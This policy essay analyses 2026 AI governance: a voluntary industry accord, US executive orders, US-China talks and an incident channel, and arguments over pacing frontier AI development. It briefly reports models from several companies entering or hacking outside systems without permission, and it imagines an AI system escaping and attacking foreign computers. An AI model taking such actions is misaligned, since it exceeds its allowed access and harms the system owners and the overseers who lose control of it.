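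None of the four layers limits how fast a company develops AI, so the accord is hardly a safety regime in the sense used here. Complying with it requires companies to give up almost nothing, and signing it reveals about as little as signing the biological weapons ban did. Outside auditors could become useful later, since a limit on development speed would require people inside the companies who could check compliance. But each company's auditors report to its own board, so its rivals would not learn of a breach.

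Internal checks are also weakest when a company is in a hurry. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report from the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Basu also reports that the accord's supporters understood it in different ways. Amodei called it "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety.

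The accord followed a series of incidents. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents. Tan's model implies that a limited disaster would not slow a race by itself, and the events of 2026 fit that so far. The incidents led companies to disclose more and promise audits, and they helped change Amodei's mind, but no leading company announced that it was slowing down alone. However, the incidents are a weak test of the model because they did so little damage.

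### What Washington would accept

The US government's actions in 2026 show a consistent preference for measures that do not slow AI development. On 21 May Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI because he did not want to risk the American lead, according to remarks quoted in Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). The version he issued on 2 June set up a voluntary framework. Developers may need to give the government up to 30 days to examine a model before its release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026).

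That period is half the shortest wait Amodei suggests, and it delays a product's release without delaying the research behind it. According to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, the administration reportedly finished the framework for developers in August and then declined to publish it. Companies and members of Congress were ready to discuss firmer measures. In the same week as the June order, OpenAI proposed a federal framework, and two members of Congress, one from each party, circulated a draft law (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). But the administration stayed with voluntary measures, and at the signing of the accord the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

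The administration may be reluctant because it thinks the danger is small, in which case even a modest sacrifice for safety is too much. Or it may accept that the danger is serious but expect China to take advantage of any delay. In the first case, the United States would be like the sceptical rival in the earlier example, who would give up only 1.5% of AI's value, and better evidence of danger might change its position. In the second, it would be in a trust dilemma, and better verification would matter more.

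Trump's remark about the lead fits the second explanation. His opposition to strong rules at home fits the first better, since evaluators and risk assessments would hardly help China. Both are probably true to some extent, and different officials may have different reasons.

### The talks with China

China and the United States held their first AI dialogue of 2026 in September, as part of their regular trade negotiations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry announcement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington. The two governments agreed to hold another round in November on AI's risks and benefits, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

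Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI. The incident channel is still worth having. If an AI system escaped in one country and attacked computers in the other, a quick warning might keep the second country from mistaking it for a deliberate attack. Both sides can accept such a measure whatever they think of their chances in the race, because it requires no restraint and doesn't change those chances.

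Even so, by 17 November the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what a government should do after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the November talks to cover human authority over important decisions and pre-release checks on advanced systems. China's summary mentioned neither. This may mean that China objects to these topics, or only that it publishes less.

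A week after the visit, The Star ran the headline *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The two leaders met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC afterwards that they thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He added that they hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant. On the same day he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

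"Minimum guardrails" is therefore one president's description of a conversation, and there is no agreed text. It is also unclear whether the promised dialogue took place in November. Neither government had announced a date by the 17th, and on the 24th an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next round as due that month. Abiri argues that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, since an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong.

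### What China might want in return

Xi's words required China to give up very little. A country that is behind in AI benefits from rules that would slow the leader, so it might support them whether or not it feared AI. China's willingness to accept limits on its own developers would be better evidence that it fears AI, but none of the steps the two governments announced would slow either country.

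Chinese diplomats wanted relief from export controls at the 2024 Geneva talks on AI. The first dialogue of 2026 was made part of trade negotiations, which suggests that China may still want to link the subjects, although the United States also agreed to that arrangement and may have chosen it for convenience. However, the United States tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips on 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen. Caixin reported on 24 November that the United States had also blacklisted several companies in South-East Asia, one of them linked to the Chinese firm Alibaba.

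Because these restrictions cost American chip companies sales, they are good evidence that the United States values its lead more than Chinese goodwill on AI safety. Amodei, the most prominent advocate of pacing, would also keep the controls, so he agrees on this point with the president, who opposes pacing.

China might still accept a regime while the controls remain. If the United States would keep them with or without a regime, they lower what China gets from racing as well as what it gets from an agreement. In the earlier example, where the leader had an 80% chance of winning, both sides gained from a regime that left that chance between about 73% and 83%. China would have a reason to refuse if the regime itself locked in tighter controls and pushed the leader's chance above that range. It would also have a reason to wait if it expected its own chip industry to improve its position within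 a few years.

Concessions such as tariff cuts could also serve as side payments without affecting the AI race. The US and Chinese governments are already negotiating cuts on about $30 billion of goods on each side, mostly things like farm products and holiday decorations, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. But these concessions are small compared with the military and commercial value that both governments see in AI, and there is no public sign that either has offered them in exchange for restraint.

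### The charge that pacing protects incumbents

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that Amodei's company would be using the law to protect itself from competitors. The charge has some force, because the costs of audits, evaluators and risk assessments don't shrink in proportion to a company's size. If compliance cost $50 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while one with revenue of $500 million would spend 10%. Competition law also normally forbids leading companies from agreeing among themselves on how fast to improve their products, which is one reason Amodei says some forms of coordination need government support.

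Amodei's own reassurance that the leading companies would lose none of their commercial advantage by pacing adds to the suspicion. If he is right, something must keep the others from catching up while the leaders wait.

The charge applies less well to the speed limit than to the paperwork, and a lot depends on what the limit measures. If a company has to wait whenever its new model is much stronger than any existing model, only the leaders would ever wait, and the companies behind would gain ground. In Fudenberg and Koh's version of pacing, too, the firm behind keeps racing until it catches up. If a company has to wait whenever its new model is much stronger than its own last one, every company waits and the ranking stays the same. A government worried about protecting incumbents could choose the first rule, but the leaders would have more reason to oppose it.

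The terms Amodei asks for are also evidence against the charge. A company looking for protection would usually want a federal law that overrode stricter state laws and shielded companies that complied from lawsuits. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei rejects both, saying that states should mostly be free to go further and that a company that complies should still be liable for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. These positions would place some burden on Anthropic if Congress adopted them, but until then they are statements like the others.

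A limit may reduce the danger for everyone even if the leading companies support it for entirely selfish reasons. Their motive still matters for the participation condition, because leaders who write the rules will choose terms that suit themselves. Somebody therefore has to check whether those terms would leave trailing companies worse off than in an open race.

### Who would lose

A company far behind the leaders has little chance of winning the race but would suffer as much as anyone from a catastrophe, so it could gain a lot from a safer race. It would lose if compliance were expensive enough to drive it out of business, or if the regime locked in the current ranking of companies and scared off its investors. Exempting companies whose models are well behind the frontier would mostly solve the first problem. The second is harder to solve because investors value a lagging company largely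 for its chance of catching up.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can let evaluators watch the training, but they can't withdraw a model once other people have copies. Checks before release therefore matter more for them than for a company that can change or switch off its model later, and a regulator might reasonably refuse some open releases altogether. The liability rules that Amodei favours could also expose them to claims over uses they can't stop. These developers would probably be the clearest losers from a strict regime, and money alone might not compensate those who believe open access is good in itself.

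Investors have a lot at stake. Basu reports that Anthropic, in its draft IPO prospectus, described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such warnings are partly a legal precaution, so they are weaker evidence of the company's beliefs than they might appear.

As a rough illustration, suppose that a 90-day wait delays all of a company's profits by three months, and that investors discount the future at 10% a year. A company valued at $2 trillion would lose about 2.4% of its value, or $47 billion. The wait is worthwhile for investors if it reduces the chance of losing everything by more than about 2.4 percentage points. If only one company waits, it may also lose customers, so the reduction in risk would have to be much larger. Someone who owns shares in all the leading companies cares less about which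 of them wins, so they have more reason than a founder to want a common rule.

On the day of the accord, Altman said that OpenAI would delay its public offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". Yet the company launched a range of products that same day to make AI more independent, and it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Delaying the offering may protect OpenAI from pressure to grow, but it doesn't slow the company's research.

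### The four groups against the three tests

The table separates what these actors have said or done from what can only be inferred. "Regime" here means one that would actually slow frontier development, not the accord or the incident channel.

| | Would the regime create value, in its view? | Would it join? | Would it keep to the regime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Known: it supports voluntary audits and warnings. Inferred: it doubts that the danger justifies much delay | Known: Trump opposes strong rules and wants to keep the lead. Inferred: it would refuse terms that narrowed the lead | Inferred: only with good evidence that China was complying |
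| China | Known: Xi wants AI to stay under human control. Inferred: little about how large it thinks the danger is | Inferred: perhaps, if the terms did not fix it in second place | Inferred: uncertain, with a strong temptation to catch up in secret |
| Leading companies | Known: several of their heads support a slower pace | Known: Amodei wants a law that binds rivals, and Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause alone. Inferred: others would also accept a common rule | Inferred: only if outsiders could report a breach to rivals or a regulator |
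| Laggards | Inferred: yes, if they take the shared danger seriously | Inferred: only if the rules let them catch up or compensated them | Inferred: weakly, since they have the most to gain from a secret advance |

The leading companies come closest to meeting the first two tests, at least by their own account, and a government could supply much of what they need to meet the third. The United States could limit how fast its own companies develop AI without China's consent, and its lead is long enough to absorb a short slowdown, but it has chosen not to impose a limit. China's position is harder to judge because no one in the 2026 talks is known to have asked it to accept a limit on development.
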